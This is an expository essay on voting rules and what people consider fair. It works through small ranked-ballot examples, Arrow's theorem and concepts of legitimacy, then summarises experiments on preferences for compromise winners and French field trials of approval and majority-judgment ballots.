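# Which Voting Rules the Public Considers Fair, and How Much That Should Count

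## Voting rules and what it means for the public to find one fair

A voting rule combines a ballot format with a method of counting to turn many people's opinions into one decision. Elections, hiring committees and clubs need voting rules, as do cities that let residents decide part of a budget and anyone who wants to combine the views of a large public on how an AI system should behave. With two options the choice of rule hardly matters, since the option that more than half the voters support has an obvious claim to win. With three or more, different rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. Theorists have compared the rules since the eighteenth century, when the Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about which was best. They mostly study which formal requirements a rule meets. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out what ordinary people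 think of the rules.

### Nine voters and three winners

Suppose nine people must choose one of three options, A, B and C, and rank them as follows.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option named most often wins. A gets four votes, C three and B two, so A wins, although five of the nine voters like A least.

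The two-round runoff, which France uses to elect its president, holds a second vote between the top two options if none wins a majority in the first. Here A and C advance, B's two supporters switch to C, and C wins five to four. In ranked-choice voting, voters rank the options on a single ballot. The option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its ballots pass to the next remaining option on each. This repeats until one option has a majority. With three options, the two rules pick the same winner if voters keep to their rankings, because dropping the weakest leaves the top two. With four, they can pick different winners, as in a nineteen-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

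B has the fewest first choices, yet in head-to-head comparisons it beats A by five to four and C by six to three. An option that beats each of the others this way is a Condorcet winner. B also wins the Borda count, in which an option earns one point for each option a voter ranks below it. A first place is therefore worth two points, a second place one and a last place none, so B has eleven points and A and C have eight each.

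Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which give fixed points for each place in a ranking, but they differ in the value of a second place. Suppose a first place earns one point, a last place earns none and a second place earns some amount *s* between the two. A then has 4 points, B has 2 + 7*s* and C has 3 + 2*s*. B leads once *s* exceeds two sevenths, and C never leads. The choice of *s* therefore decides this election, and nothing in the nine ballots determines what *s* should be.

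Under approval voting, voters mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking doesn't determine an approval ballot, because it shows the order of the options but not which ones the voter finds acceptable. The same nine rankings can therefore produce different winners even when everyone votes honestly. If all nine voters mark only their favourite, A wins with four marks. If they all mark their top two, B wins with nine. If the two supporters of B also mark C and everyone else marks only their favourite, C wins with five.

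Evaluative voting, in which voters grade every option on a scale and the highest total wins, depends on the same kind of judgement. Suppose grades run from 0 to 4, and each voter gives their favourite a 4 and their last choice a 0. If everyone gives their second choice a 1, the totals are 16 for A, 15 for B and 14 for C. If everyone gives it a 3, B wins easily with 29. Defenders of grading consider this a strength because the result reflects how much voters like their second choice as well as its rank.

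Theorists do not all agree that B ought to win. Condorcet's test and Borda's pick the same option in this example, but they can pick different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods opens with a case of twenty-one voters and four candidates. One candidate beats every rival head to head, the closest by eleven votes to ten, but another has the highest Borda score, with 44 points to the first candidate's 38. Both tests have serious defenders, and the dispute remains open.

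### Axioms, and why every rule breaks one

In voting theory, an axiom is a formal requirement that a rule may meet or break. One familiar axiom requires a rule to treat all voters alike, so that the result depends only on how many people cast each ballot. Every rule above meets it. Another, monotonicity, requires that extra support never hurt an option. The two-round runoff and ranked-choice voting both fail it.

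The same encyclopedia entry has an example with seventeen voters. Six rank A over B over C, five rank C over A over B, four rank B over C over A, and two rank B over A over C. A and B have six first choices each and C has five, so C drops out and A beats B by eleven to six. If the last two voters move A to first place, A has eight first choices, C has five and B has four. B then drops out, its four remaining supporters move to C, and C beats A by nine to eight, so A loses because two voters ranked it higher.

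In a related failure, voters can get a result they prefer by staying home. Suppose that among eleven voters, four rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, one ranks C over A over B, and three rank C over B over A. Under the runoff, C wins. If two of A's four supporters stay home, A drops out first and B wins, which those two prefer to C. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner where there is one will sometimes produce this failure too. These examples don't show how often such cases occur in real elections, but they do show that theorists who agree on the facts can still recommend different rules because they disagree about which failure is worse.

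The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result of this kind in 1951. He showed that with more than two options, no procedure for turning voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions together. It must work for any combination of rankings. It must always produce an ordering, never a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It must put one option above another when every voter does. No single voter's preferences may always prevail. And the collective order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. Plurality breaks the last condition in the nine-voter example. A leads C by four votes to three, but if B's two supporters swap B and C on their ballots, C leads A by five to four, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against C.

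The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that the impossibility depends on the procedure having to handle every possible combination of rankings, and on voters supplying only rankings. The proof therefore doesn't go as far as some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, who conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Suppose the options lie along a line, as temperatures or budgets do, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority comparisons then always yield a consistent order. The nine voters fit this pattern with B in the middle, and their order is B, C, A. If voters grade the options instead, ranking them by median grade meets versions of all five conditions, though a similar impossibility returns if voters may mean quite different things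 by the same grade. Arrow's result also doesn't make all rules equally bad. He called his conditions "value judgments", and people may reasonably give up one to keep the others.

### Fair, legitimate, accepted, liked

People who call a vote fair may mean several different things, and the evidence is easy to misread if these are confused. Perceived fairness is how fair people say a rule or its result is. Perceived legitimacy is their belief that a decision was properly made and ought to be accepted, even by those who dislike it. Acceptance is going along with the decision, for whatever reason. Satisfaction is being pleased, and it depends heavily on outcome favourability, meaning whether the person got the result they wanted.

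All of these are facts about what people think or do. Normative legitimacy is whether a decision has a rightful claim to be accepted, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the distinction to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its subjects had a certain faith in it. Most political philosophers instead use the word for something that has to be justified. Joseph Raz, for example, distinguished an authority that people merely obey from one that has the right to rule. John Rawls considered legitimacy in this second sense a weaker demand than justice, so on his view a legitimate institution can produce an unjust result.

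The nine voters can illustrate how these differ. Suppose they belong to a club with money for one project, and A has won by plurality. One supporter of C thinks it absurd that the project most members like least should win. She accepts the decision and pays her share because leaving the club would cost her more, but she resents it and thinks it unfair. A supporter of A is delighted with the project, but he has seen the rankings and privately agrees that the method is unfair. A supporter of B dislikes the project too, but she voted for the club's rules years ago and thinks a properly counted vote binds everybody, so she considers the decision legitimate. Now suppose the secretary had left a tenth member off the voting list and nobody noticed. All nine might believe the vote was in order, but on most accounts of normative legitimacy they would be wrong.

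The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it meets people's own standards for justifying power, which is a stronger test than whether they approve of it. This matters for surveys about voting. A person may rate plurality as fair because it is the rule they know, but also believe that an option most people like least should not win, which can happen under plurality. A survey question about the rule records the first opinion but not the second. People also disagree about how much weight either opinion should have in choosing a rule.

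Scholars of the European Union distinguish three grounds on which people might accept a decision. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' chances to take part and express their preferences, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve the common good. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), which comes from the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness of the process in between. For a voting rule, input legitimacy depends roughly on what the ballot lets people express, throughput legitimacy on whether the count is honest and can be followed, and output legitimacy on whether the winning option is any good. Schmidt argued in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) that legitimacy requires a sound process, but that such a process cannot replace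 the other two.

It is less clear that the public makes these distinctions. Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, asked 90 German-speaking respondents in Switzerland, mostly students, to judge descriptions of local decisions on eight statements. Some concerned input ("I could influence the outcome"), others the fairness of the process or the respondent's willingness to go along with it. The answers were so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 74 per cent of their variation. The sample was small and young, so this is only suggestive, but a high score on one such question may reflect general goodwill towards a decision more than a judgement about voting.

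### How researchers find out what people think

The simplest method is to describe a rule and ask people to rate it. Weil and Hänggli Fricker asked respondents to imagine that their home municipality had 100,000 Swiss francs to spend on one of five projects. They randomly varied who proposed the projects, how the choice was made and whether the respondent's preferred project won, which lets researchers isolate the effect of each feature. Each respondent rated three of the sixteen resulting scenarios. Every kind of vote scored far higher than a decision by the town executive. A simple majority vote raised the legitimacy score by 1.40 standard deviations and a vote by ranking raised it by 1.57, but the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Quadratic voting, in which people have a budget of votes and use up the square of the number they give to any option, scored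 about 0.3 standard deviations below the majority vote. The researchers suspect that the short description failed to convey its benefits. This is a general weakness of the method, because respondents are rating a description of a rule they may never have used.

Ratings given after people have voted with a rule avoid that problem, because participants know whether the ballot confused them and whether it let them express what they thought. If they also know who won, their rating may partly reflect how they feel about the result, so careful studies either withhold the result or compare the ratings of voters whose side won and voters whose side lost. Ratings after a single use also cannot show how people would feel about the rule after ten years.

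Other studies show participants the rankings of some group, like the table above, and ask which option should win, without mentioning rules. Participants have no stake in the answer, so self-interest has little influence, and they need no technical vocabulary. They often favour compromise options such as B, but their reasons are harder to establish. B is the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner and the only option that nobody ranks last, and a participant may choose it for any of these reasons. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the criteria favour different options, like the one with twenty-one voters. Even then, someone can like the winner a rule produces and dislike the rule, perhaps because the count is hard to follow.

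Asking people to choose a rule for their own group, and then applying it, gives their answer consequences, but it also brings self-interest back into the choice. Among the nine voters, those who know the rankings do best under plurality if they support A, ranked-choice voting if they support C, and the Borda count if they support B. A choice made before people learn which side they are on is better evidence of what they think is fair, although it may also reflect how much risk they are willing to take.

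Actual compliance, such as paying the levy or obeying the new regulation, is the hardest to observe. When people agree with a survey item like "I would be willing to go along with the decision", they are only predicting their own behavior. Compliance matters because decisions have little effect without it, but it is poor evidence of belief. Weil and Hänggli Fricker, drawing on the political scientist Viktoria Kaina, note that people may accept a decision out of habit, or because refusing would leave them worse off than giving way.

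## Who people think should win when voting rules disagree

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, the economists Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) showed 405 students in Zurich how groups of people ranked several options and asked them to pick a winner for each group. Each student acted as a "social planner", who decides for five strangers and has nothing to gain or lose. The strangers were online workers who would each receive $15 for doing one of five tasks, such as transcribing audio or checking tweets for hate speech. Each option was a different way of dividing the tasks among them. The workers had ranked the tasks beforehand, so the researchers knew how each would rank any three options.

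Because the planners saw the options only as geometric symbols, they couldn't tell which worker would get which task, so they couldn't overrule a worker who, say, didn't mind reading hate speech. One planner in four had a real group, whose rankings appeared unlabeled among the others, so any choice might take effect. The workers had no reason to misreport their rankings, since they didn't know how the planners would use them.

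With five people and three options, there are 42 different sets of rankings if we ignore who holds which ranking and what the options are called. Nearly all rules agree on many of them. Ambuehl and Bernheim kept the 17 that best separate the well-known rules.

### Majority favourites that lost

In one of the 17 groups, two people rank A over B over C and three rank C over A over B. C has a majority of first choices, so it wins under plurality, the two-round runoff and ranked-choice voting, and is also the Condorcet winner. A wins under the Borda count. If a second place is worth *s* points, as in the nine-voter example, A has 2 + 3*s* points and C has 3, so A wins whenever *s* is more than a third, and in the Borda count it is a half. Of the students, 86 per cent chose A and 13 per cent chose C.

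In another group, one person ranks A over B over C and four rank C over B over A. Everybody puts B second, so B gets 5*s* points to C's 4 and wins only if a second place is worth more than 0.8 of a first. Choosing B means denying four people their favourite to spare one person their last choice. 70 per cent of the students chose C, but 29 per cent chose B.

The table adds two groups that lie between these. In all four, at least three of the five people share the same first choice.

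| Rankings of the five people | Majority's first choice | Compromise option | Compromise has more points if *s* exceeds | Chose majority's first choice | Chose compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A–B–C, 3 C–A–B | C | A | 1/3 | 13% | 86% |
| 1 A–B–C, 2 A–C–B, 2 C–B–A | A | C | 1/2 | 36% | 64% |
| 2 A–B–C, 3 C–B–A | C | B | 3/5 | 38% | 61% |
| 1 A–B–C, 4 C–B–A | C | B | 4/5 | 70% | 29% |

In the third row, most students picked B because it was nobody's last choice, even though it was nobody's first choice either and the Borda count elects C. The fourth row differs only in that one person ranks C first instead of A, and there most students picked C. The students did give weight to majorities, but they wanted a larger one before they would leave someone with their worst option.

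Majority comparisons can also fail to produce a winner. In one group, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three to two, and all three options tie under the Borda count. Even so, 73 per cent of the students chose A. One person in the group ranked A last, two ranked B last and two ranked C last.

### Matching each person to a rule

To find out how many students reasoned in each way, Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student to the rule that best explained all 17 of their choices. Each rule predicts a choice for each group. Plurality predicts C, A, C and C in the four rows of the table, while negative voting, in which the option with the fewest last places wins, predicts A, C, B and B. They assumed that a person follows one rule most of the time and otherwise picks at random, and calculated which rule, with how much randomness, made that person's choices most probable. A correct prediction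 counted for less if the rule predicted a tie instead of a single winner. They compared 22 rules. They also tested a version of each that turns every ranking upside down, to detect students who were acting out of spite, and found almost none.

In the 2021 version of the paper, 62.5 per cent of the students matched a scoring rule with *s* above a half. Such rules give more weight to avoiding last places than to winning first places, while the Borda count weighs the two equally. The two most common matches were the Borda count and rules close to negative voting, with *s* above 0.8. Together they accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of students, depending on whether the analysis also used the students' statements about which options were equally good. Only about one per cent matched plurality. Fewer than five per cent matched the main version of Condorcet's rule, or 10.6 per cent counting every rule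 that elects a Condorcet winner where there is one. Runoff rules accounted for five to seven per cent.

The matched rules fit the students' choices closely. The matched rule explained every choice for 42 per cent of the students, and the average student seemed to choose at random in fewer than two of the 17 groups. When the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated students who always chose at random, the estimated share of random choices was over four times as high.

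This method could miss a popular rule that the researchers hadn't thought of, so they also searched for clusters of students who resembled one another more than they resembled any listed rule. The largest cluster had 19 students, and its typical choices differed from near-negative voting in one of 17 groups. The researchers also predicted each choice from the student's other choices, giving partial credit when a rule predicted a tie. The predictions scored 0.85 on a scale where random choices would score 0.33, but they still scored 0.76 when the same rules were assigned to the wrong students. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from tendencies that most students share, and the method is better at describing the students as a whole than at telling one student's rule from another's.

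Groups with four options allow a more direct test. Suppose two people rank the options ABCD from best to worst, and three others rank them BACD, BCDA and CDAB. A beats each other option by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A and B each have two first places and one last place, and B has two second places, while A has one second and one third. Any scoring rule that gives more points for a higher place therefore ranks B above A. B got 69 per cent of the choices and A got 21 per cent. Only 11.6 per cent of the students chose the Condorcet winner both here and in a similar group, and some of them were probably following plurality, under which A and B tie. Ambuehl and Bernheim estimate that six or seven per cent actually follow a Condorcet rule.

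The match describes a pattern in the students' choices, not a belief about voting. Few of the students knew any voting theory, and at most three per cent of those who answered questions about it could name the Borda count, Arrow's theorem or Condorcet's paradox of circular majorities.

### Why an option nobody wants can change the choice

Ambuehl and Bernheim also tested whether planners would accept something like Arrow's last condition, which says that a choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. In one group of five, one person ranks A over B over C, one ranks A over C over B, and three rank B over A over C. When all three options were available, 63 per cent of the students chose A, 36.5 per cent chose B and almost nobody chose C. When the researchers made C unavailable but still showed where each person ranked it, 57 per cent still chose A. When they removed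 C from the rankings as well, so that students saw only that three people preferred B to A and two preferred A to B, 99 per cent chose B.

Four of the five people rank C last, and the fifth ranks B last. If C is a bad option, as the first four rankings suggest, the fifth person must really dislike B. Nobody ranks A last. A student who cares how strongly people feel can therefore use C to compare A with B, even though C cannot win. Condorcet objected to the Borda count because it lets comparisons with a third candidate affect the choice between two others. Most of the students evidently thought such comparisons were relevant.

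The students also guessed what wage a worker would want for doing their first, second or third choice of task. If a student guesses $4, $5 and $9, the second task is $1 worse than the first and $4 better than the third, so adding up the workers' welfare in money makes a second place worth four fifths of a first. Students whose guesses implied a higher value for second place tended to favour compromise more, but the link was weak. Across both kinds of decision, when the implied value was 0.1 higher, the value that best fitted a student's choices was about 0.017 higher, and for the work tasks alone the link could have been chance. The value that fitted a student's choices about work tasks was a much better guide to that student's choices in separate decisions about donations to political parties, although the student's guesses about the two were unrelated. People therefore seem to use rankings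 partly as clues to how others feel and partly because they think ranks matter in themselves.

Theories of justice also bear on how much a second place should be worth. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) identifies the rule that best serves each of three ideals, and the results are the three best-known scoring rules. Utilitarians want the largest total well-being, which leads to the Borda count. If each person's values for three options fall at random, evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.25, so the value of a second place is exactly halfway between last and first. The maximin ideal, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares, leads to negative voting, and maximax, which judges by the best-off person, leads to plurality.

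On this reading, most of the Zurich students fell somewhere between utilitarianism and maximin, and hardly anyone agreed with the ideal behind plurality. But a utilitarian with no special concern for the worst-off would also give second place more than half a point if they believed that people hate their last choice more than they love their first. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to know how strongly participants think others feel about the options.

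### Politicians and the public in other countries

Students might reason differently about politics than about assigning chores to online workers. The same students also chose, for groups of Swiss citizens, which of five parties would receive a donation of 30 Swiss francs, again without knowing which symbol stood for which party. They leaned less towards compromise than in the work tasks. The share matching rules with *s* above a half was 13.6 percentage points lower, and the share matching plurality or rules with the same predictions was about six points higher. Majority winners still received only about 19 per cent of the choices in the four-option groups, against about 20 for work tasks.

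Ambuehl and Bernheim then recruited 805 adults in the United States and 712 in Sweden, who chose, on behalf of five fellow citizens, which of four well-known charities should receive a donation. The mix of rules was almost the same in both countries, and rules with *s* above a half were popular in each. This gives little support to the idea that the countries' very different welfare policies reflect disagreement about how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Only 8.0 per cent of Americans and 5.8 per cent of Swedes picked the Condorcet winner in both of the four-option groups designed to detect Condorcet rules. However, these samples saw only seven groups with three options, which cannot distinguish between plurality, Condorcet and most runoff rules. The results are therefore better evidence that the countries are similar than of the exact share of people who follow each rule.

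The same people also read about two candidates for national leader, one whom most citizens either love or hate, and another who is nobody's favourite but acceptable to most. 80 per cent said the second better represents the will of the citizens. The wording encouraged that answer, because participants read that the divisive candidate would exhilarate "some" citizens and devastate "many others". People who had favoured compromise more strongly in the donation choices were slightly more likely to prefer the compromise candidate, but the relationship was barely distinguishable from chance.

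Elected politicians owe their seats to votes, so they might be expected to think more in terms of majorities. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to a similar experiment, and 423 took part. Each saw six sets of rankings and decided which of three political foundations should receive €30 on behalf of five citizens. The foundations were identified only by letters so that politicians could not favour their own side. Respondents came from across the political spectrum, and the researchers weighted the responses by age, education and party, but the sixth who replied may still differ from their colleagues in other ways.

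On average the legislators gave substantially more weight to avoiding last choices than to granting first choices. This tendency was strongest among members of centre parties and weakest among members of the parties furthest to the left and right. A parallel sample of well over a thousand members of the German public did not differ significantly from the politicians. Members of the public underestimated how much both politicians and their fellow citizens would favour compromise, even though they had a financial incentive to guess accurately.

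The legislators in the German study estimated how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent a donation to the foundation they ranked first, second or last. If the legislators had simply added up those amounts, they would have sided with majorities far more often. Their choices fit better with a rule that gives more weight to a gain for someone who is badly off than to an equal gain for someone who is well off. Their beliefs about other people's feelings therefore don't fully explain their preference for compromise, which plausibly also reflects a wish to limit inequality between winners and losers.

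Sandro Ambuehl worked on all of these studies, which used essentially the same method in Switzerland, the United States, Sweden and Germany. Their results agree, so the finding does not depend on one population, but a flaw in the method could still explain it. Ruling that out would require independent teams using other designs.

### A majority's better half

Sertel and Giritligil Kara ran two earlier studies in Istanbul, each with 288 students, on a different majority principle: the idea that an option deserves to win only if a majority ranks it in the top half of the options. The Condorcet and Borda winners can both fail this test. Suppose five people rank four options as follows.

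| Person | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A | D |
| 4 | D | B | A | C |
| 5 | C | D | A | B |

A beats every other option by three to two and has nine Borda points against seven for each of the others. Yet three of the five people rank A third out of four, and could reasonably complain that the group has chosen an option most of them consider one of the worse ones. The majoritarian compromise, the rule Sertel favoured, avoids this. It counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until some option has the support of a majority. Here B and D each have three supporters once second places are added, while A has only two.

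According to Ambuehl and Bernheim, the Istanbul research compared the majoritarian compromise with the Condorcet and Borda rules in hypothetical choices between abstract options. It used only four sets of rankings, which left many other rules untested. The Zurich results also count against the majoritarian compromise as a description of how most people choose. The rule elects any option that a majority ranks first, so it picks the majority's first choice in all four rows of the earlier table. Most students agreed with it only in the last row. At least with three options, they cared about how many people would end up with their worst option, even when another option already had majority support.

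### From a preferred winner to a preferred rule

The planners chose the option they considered best for a group. They did not rate the fairness of a voting method, and nobody told them which rule their choices resembled. Their choices therefore do not show that people would want a near-negative scoring rule for their elections, even if most people want the winner it would produce. The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others*, a summary of the research for general readers, goes some way towards treating the choices as a judgement about voting methods when it describes methods that consider only people's favourites as the opposite of what people consider fair.

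Ambuehl and Bernheim defend their approach by arguing that people who choose between rules have to work out what each rule would do, which is hard, and might reject an appealing rule once they saw its results. Plurality is a likely example, since in the first row of the table it elects an option that only 13 per cent of the students picked. Weil and Hänggli Fricker's Swiss respondents, who judged only descriptions, thought well of a simple majority vote, but students in Switzerland who saw the rankings mostly rejected majority winners.

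Ambuehl and Bernheim also deliberately excluded ideas about fair procedure, such as the belief that each person should have one vote, which might lead people to reject a rule even if they like its winners. Specialists choosing a rule for real use have to consider how voters will behave under it as well as who should ideally win. When 22 voting theorists held an informal vote on 18 rules, approval voting came first and ranked-choice voting second, though few of the Zurich students' choices resembled ranked-choice voting.

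The size of the group may also matter. A scoring rule elects the same option whether five people or five million vote, as long as the proportions are the same, but people may sympathise more with one worker in a group of five who is stuck with the job they like least than with 20 per cent of an electorate. The planners also knew that each worker had to do the task they received, which makes a last place easy to imagine as a burden. That would fit with their weaker preference for compromise when the decision was about a donation to a party. And because the planners could not see what the options were, they could not judge whether a minority's objection was reasonable or whether a majority had a right to what it wanted. In real disputes, such questions may lead people to side with a majority or a minority for reasons that rankings don't capture.

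The experiments differ most from an election in that the planners could trust the rankings, whereas voters who know the rule can change their ballots to suit it. In the group where two people rank A over B over C and three rank C over A over B, the Borda count elects A by 3.5 points to 3 if the ballots are honest. If C's three supporters all move A to last place, C still has 3 points, B has 2.5 and A has 2, so the majority gets its favourite instead of the compromise. A rule closer to negative voting does not solve the problem. If a second place is worth 0.9 and the same three people move A to last place, B wins with 4.5 points, although those three like B least and nobody in the group ranks it first.

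Ambuehl and Bernheim took up this difficulty in *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a December 2024 revision that the American Economic Review published in May 2026. They confirm that most people put more weight on sparing others their last choice than on giving them their first. They also conclude that the principles that make manipulation difficult tend to produce outcomes people find unappealing. A rule that elects the compromise when everyone is honest may therefore fail to elect it when voters have something at stake, and people who would have chosen that compromise for strangers may still have good reason to prefer a different rule for themselves.

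## Approval and evaluative ballots tried in France and Switzerland

The Zurich planners picked winners for strangers from finished rankings and did not mark ballots themselves. In France, researchers have offered unfamiliar ballots to real voters on election day since 2002. During the first round of a presidential election, they set up booths beside the official ones and invite people who have just voted to vote again, for the same candidates, under another rule. They write to registered voters beforehand to explain the rule, and they often hold a public meeting. At the booths, the researchers copy the official routine, with envelopes, a ballot box, assessors and a signature book.

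The experimental second vote does not count toward the election result. Baujard and Igersheim (2010) point out in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* that a binding test would require different rules for different groups of voters in the same presidential election, which the constitution forbids. The ballots show how people use a rule and whom it might elect, but only comments and questionnaires show what people think of it, and the researchers collected far fewer of these.

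| Year | Places | Ballot tried | People taking part | Share of official voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | Approval | 2,597 | 78% |
| 2007 | Orsay | Majority judgment | 1,752 | 74% |
| 2007 | Illkirch-Graffenstaden, Louvigny, Cigné | Approval, and grades from 0 to 2 | 2,836 | 62% |
| 2007 | Faches-Thumesnil | Ranking | 960 | 60% |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | Approval, and one of three grading scales | 2,340 | 54% |

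### Approval voting in 2002

Sixteen candidates stood in the first round of France's presidential election in April 2002. President Jacques Chirac, a conservative, came first with 19.9 per cent of the vote. Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right won 16.9 per cent and beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to the runoff by less than one point. In *Approval Voting*, Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003) describe a trial of the method held that day in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in Orsay, a university town near Paris. Over 90 per cent of voters took part in the village, where neighbours could see who did, and about 76 per cent took part in Orsay.

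Participants approved 3.15 candidates on average, and only 11 per cent approved just one. The researchers couldn't compare these approvals directly with the official result, because few of Le Pen's voters took part and two towns don't represent France. Instead, they estimated how readily approval of each candidate turned into an official vote. With Chirac's figure set at 1, Le Pen's was 1.16, Jospin's was 0.73, and that of Christiane Taubira, another left-wing candidate, was 0.08. In their model, a voter who approves several candidates votes for one of them with a probability proportional to these figures, so someone who approved only Jospin and Taubira would have about a 90 per cent chance of voting for Jospin.

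Researchers estimated from the national result that 36.7 per cent of French voters would have approved Chirac, 32.9 per cent Jospin, 27.1 per cent the centrist François Bayrou and 25.1 per cent Le Pen. Le Pen would have fallen from second place to fourth. The estimate assumes that approvals relate to votes across France in the same way as in one village and one university town, which nobody could check.

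Laslier and Vander Straeten conclude that voters easily understood and accepted approval voting. The evidence for understanding is fairly good, since participants spoiled only ten ballots. The evidence for acceptance is the high participation rate and comments that the researchers call "usually quite enthusiastic and supportive". But people may take part out of curiosity, and those who stop to chat with researchers are probably the ones who enjoyed it. Only one of the 2007 teams asked voters more carefully.

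### Majority judgment at Orsay in 2007

In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) describe testing their own method at three polling stations in Orsay. The ballot asked voters to judge "in conscience" what kind of president each candidate would be, on a scale of Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and to Reject. French schoolchildren know all of these grades except the last. A candidate's result is the median grade, the middle one when all the candidate's grades are ranked. This is the highest grade that a majority of voters think the candidate meets or exceeds.

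With six grades and twelve candidates, some candidates must share a median grade. To rank them, majority judgment compares the share of voters who graded each candidate above the median with the share who graded that candidate below it. If the share above is larger, the grade gets a plus, otherwise a minus. Among tied candidates with a plus, the one with the larger share above ranks higher. Among those with a minus, the one with the smaller share below ranks higher. The table shows the results for five of the twelve candidates.

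| Candidate | Above median | Median grade | Below median | Place by majority judgment | Official place at these stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou (centre) | 44.3% | Good | 30.6% | 1 | 3 |
| Ségolène Royal (Socialist) | 39.4% | Good | 41.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative) | 38.9% | Good | 46.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Dominique Voynet (Green) | 29.8% | Acceptable | 46.6% | 4 | 7 |
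| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 25.7% | to Reject | none | 12 | 4 |

Le Pen came fourth in the official vote, but 74 per cent of the participants gave him the lowest grade, and he finished last. Sarkozy received more grades of Excellent than any other candidate, but also far more rejections than Royal or Bayrou.

Majority judgment doesn't always favour the centrist candidate. At one of the three stations, Royal and Bayrou both had a median of Good with a plus. Royal ranked first because 42.4 per cent of voters graded her above Good, against 40.8 per cent for Bayrou, even though many more voters graded her below it. The same ballots imply that Bayrou would have beaten her head to head by 53.5 per cent to 46.5. Balinski and Laraki use this case to answer critics who say that their method favours centrists. It also shows that the method can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

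One voter in three gave their highest grade to two or more candidates, and only 14 per cent used all six grades. Balinski and Laraki infer that voters do not have a ranking of the candidates in mind, although voting theory usually assumes they do. At the least, many voters chose not to separate their favourites. The grades also seem sincere, since the ballots gave Royal 52.3 per cent against Sarkozy, close to the 51.3 per cent she won at these stations in the official runoff two weeks later.

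The evidence on what voters thought of the ballot is much weaker. Team members had the impression that participants were very glad to be able to judge every candidate, and a journalist's television interviews with participants support that impression. Several people said the trial had led them to vote for the first time. Balinski and Laraki also write that voters were "particularly happy" with the grade "to Reject", but they infer this from voters using it more than any other grade. With twelve candidates, most of them from small parties, voters would probably have used it most whether or not they liked having it. The researchers were also describing the reception of a method they had invented.

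### Asking voters about the ballot

Baujard and Igersheim ran a separate trial on the same day in April 2007 at three polling stations in Illkirch-Graffenstaden, near Strasbourg, two in Louvigny, near Caen, and one in the village of Cigné. On a single sheet, participants circled the candidates they approved and graded each candidate 0, 1 or 2. After correction for who took part and where, Bayrou came first under approval voting with 42.8 per cent, ahead of Royal with 41.6 and Sarkozy, the actual winner, with 35.9. The researchers say Bayrou would have won the presidency under approval voting. But his 1.2-point lead comes from a model like the one used in 2002, and the parties had campaigned for a two-round election.

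They also handed out a questionnaire, which gives the best evidence from these trials of what voters thought. Of those who answered the question about clarity, 66.9 per cent found the approval ballot clear and another 16.6 per cent found it "a little" clear. For grading, the figures were 78.6 and 10.6 per cent. Participants also said which kinds of official election, if any, each method could be used in, and could name several. According to Baujard and Igersheim, 75.1 per cent thought approval voting could be used in official elections, and 87.9 per cent thought so of grading.

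These percentages are shares of all the answers given, so a person who named two kinds of election counts twice and a person who answered "no election" counts once. The results are less favourable when counted by person. Of the 1,275 people who returned a questionnaire, 720 (56 per cent) said that grading could be used to elect a president, and 503 (39 per cent) said the same of approval voting. Thirty per cent would not use approval voting in any election, against 17 per cent for grading. Grading still ranks ahead, as in the published figures, but approval voting falls well short of a majority for presidential elections, the kind in which people had just tried it. Some people may have left the question blank, which would make these shares slightly too low.

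Baujard and Igersheim suggest that people preferred grading because they knew it from school and sport. Another possible reason is that many disliked how approval voting forced them to put a candidate they merely tolerated either with their favourites or with those they rejected. On the ballots, when participants gave a candidate the middle grade, they withheld approval in 5,231 cases and gave it in 2,095. Of those who did not approve Bayrou, 42 per cent still gave him a 1.

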